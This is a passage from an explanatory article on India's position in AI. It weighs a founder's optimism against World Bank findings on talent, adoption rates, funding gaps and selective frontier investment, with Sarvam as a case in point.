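The complaint about skills seems to conflict with a World Bank ranking, cited by The Indian Express, that puts India second in the world for AI talent and 68th for infrastructure. The likely explanation is that India has many engineers but few specialised researchers. That would fit Damani's argument, since building applications requires engineers more than people who can design a new model.

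### Doubts about the cost advantage

AI may reduce the value of cheap engineering. If AI can write much of the code, wages become a smaller part of a product's cost, and a company in San Francisco has less reason to send the work to India. The World Bank already sees growing pressure on countries that depend on call centres and other outsourced office work. Damani's advantage will then depend more on Indian companies' knowledge of their customers than on low wages.

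He also told Bloomberg that India adopts new technologies much faster than most developed countries, but the evidence on AI doesn't support this. About 23% of Indian firms with at least five employees use AI, compared with 43% in the United States, according to The Indian Express. The gap is proportionally larger for paid AI. *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* (Basu, 2026) reports that 3.5% of Indian firms buy AI software or subscriptions, compared with 23.1% of American firms.

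The second comparison is more worrying for an investor, because a startup can't survive on customers who use free tools. Indian AI companies can sell abroad, as Emergent does, but there they compete with American companies that have raised more money. Damani also manages a fund that invests in startups, so he stands to gain from optimism about them.

### Investing selectively in frontier work

The World Bank's advice for India lies between these two positions. In its October report, the bank found that India is better placed than most developing countries to adopt, adapt and advance AI at the same time, but recommended concentrating frontier investment on a few areas, such as multilingual models, health and agriculture, and low-cost AI. In Webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026), Vincent Belinga, a senior economist at the bank, likewise advised India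 to expand existing applications and choose frontier investments carefully instead of building every kind of advanced model from scratch.

Under this plan, private investors would pay for much of the computing. Business Today's *Around 75% of firms in India are still not using artificial intelligence* reports that the bank wants India to attract private money into computing and data centres, as well as into research where the country has an advantage. The bank proposes using the IndiaAI Mission to attract this money and reserving more public support for research that benefits many companies but earns little for any one of them. Most of the mission's budget remains unreleased, so it cannot yet do either.

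Sarvam is the clearest test of the selective approach. It released two of its own models at the government's AI summit in February 2026, and the World Bank lists it among the few developing-country projects making progress with models built from scratch for local languages. It has done this with hundreds of millions of dollars rather than tens of billions, but Mishra says Indian companies struggle in that range too. Family offices usually write cheques far too small for such a round, and Sarvam needed a large IT company among its investors.

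Raising another $300 million probably matters more to companies of this kind than the 70-fold gap with the United States. Even if India left general-purpose frontier models to others, it could still need several funding rounds as large as Sarvam's to build AI for speech, health or farming.

Mishra told Asianet Newsable that India will do extremely well once attention moves from generating intelligence to using it in health care, education and banking. That depends on Indian developers continuing to get good models cheaply, but the World Bank finds that the share of notable new models released openly has fallen steadily since 2020. If the best models are available only at their owners' prices, applications will cost more to build, and the case for paying for Indian models will be stronger.
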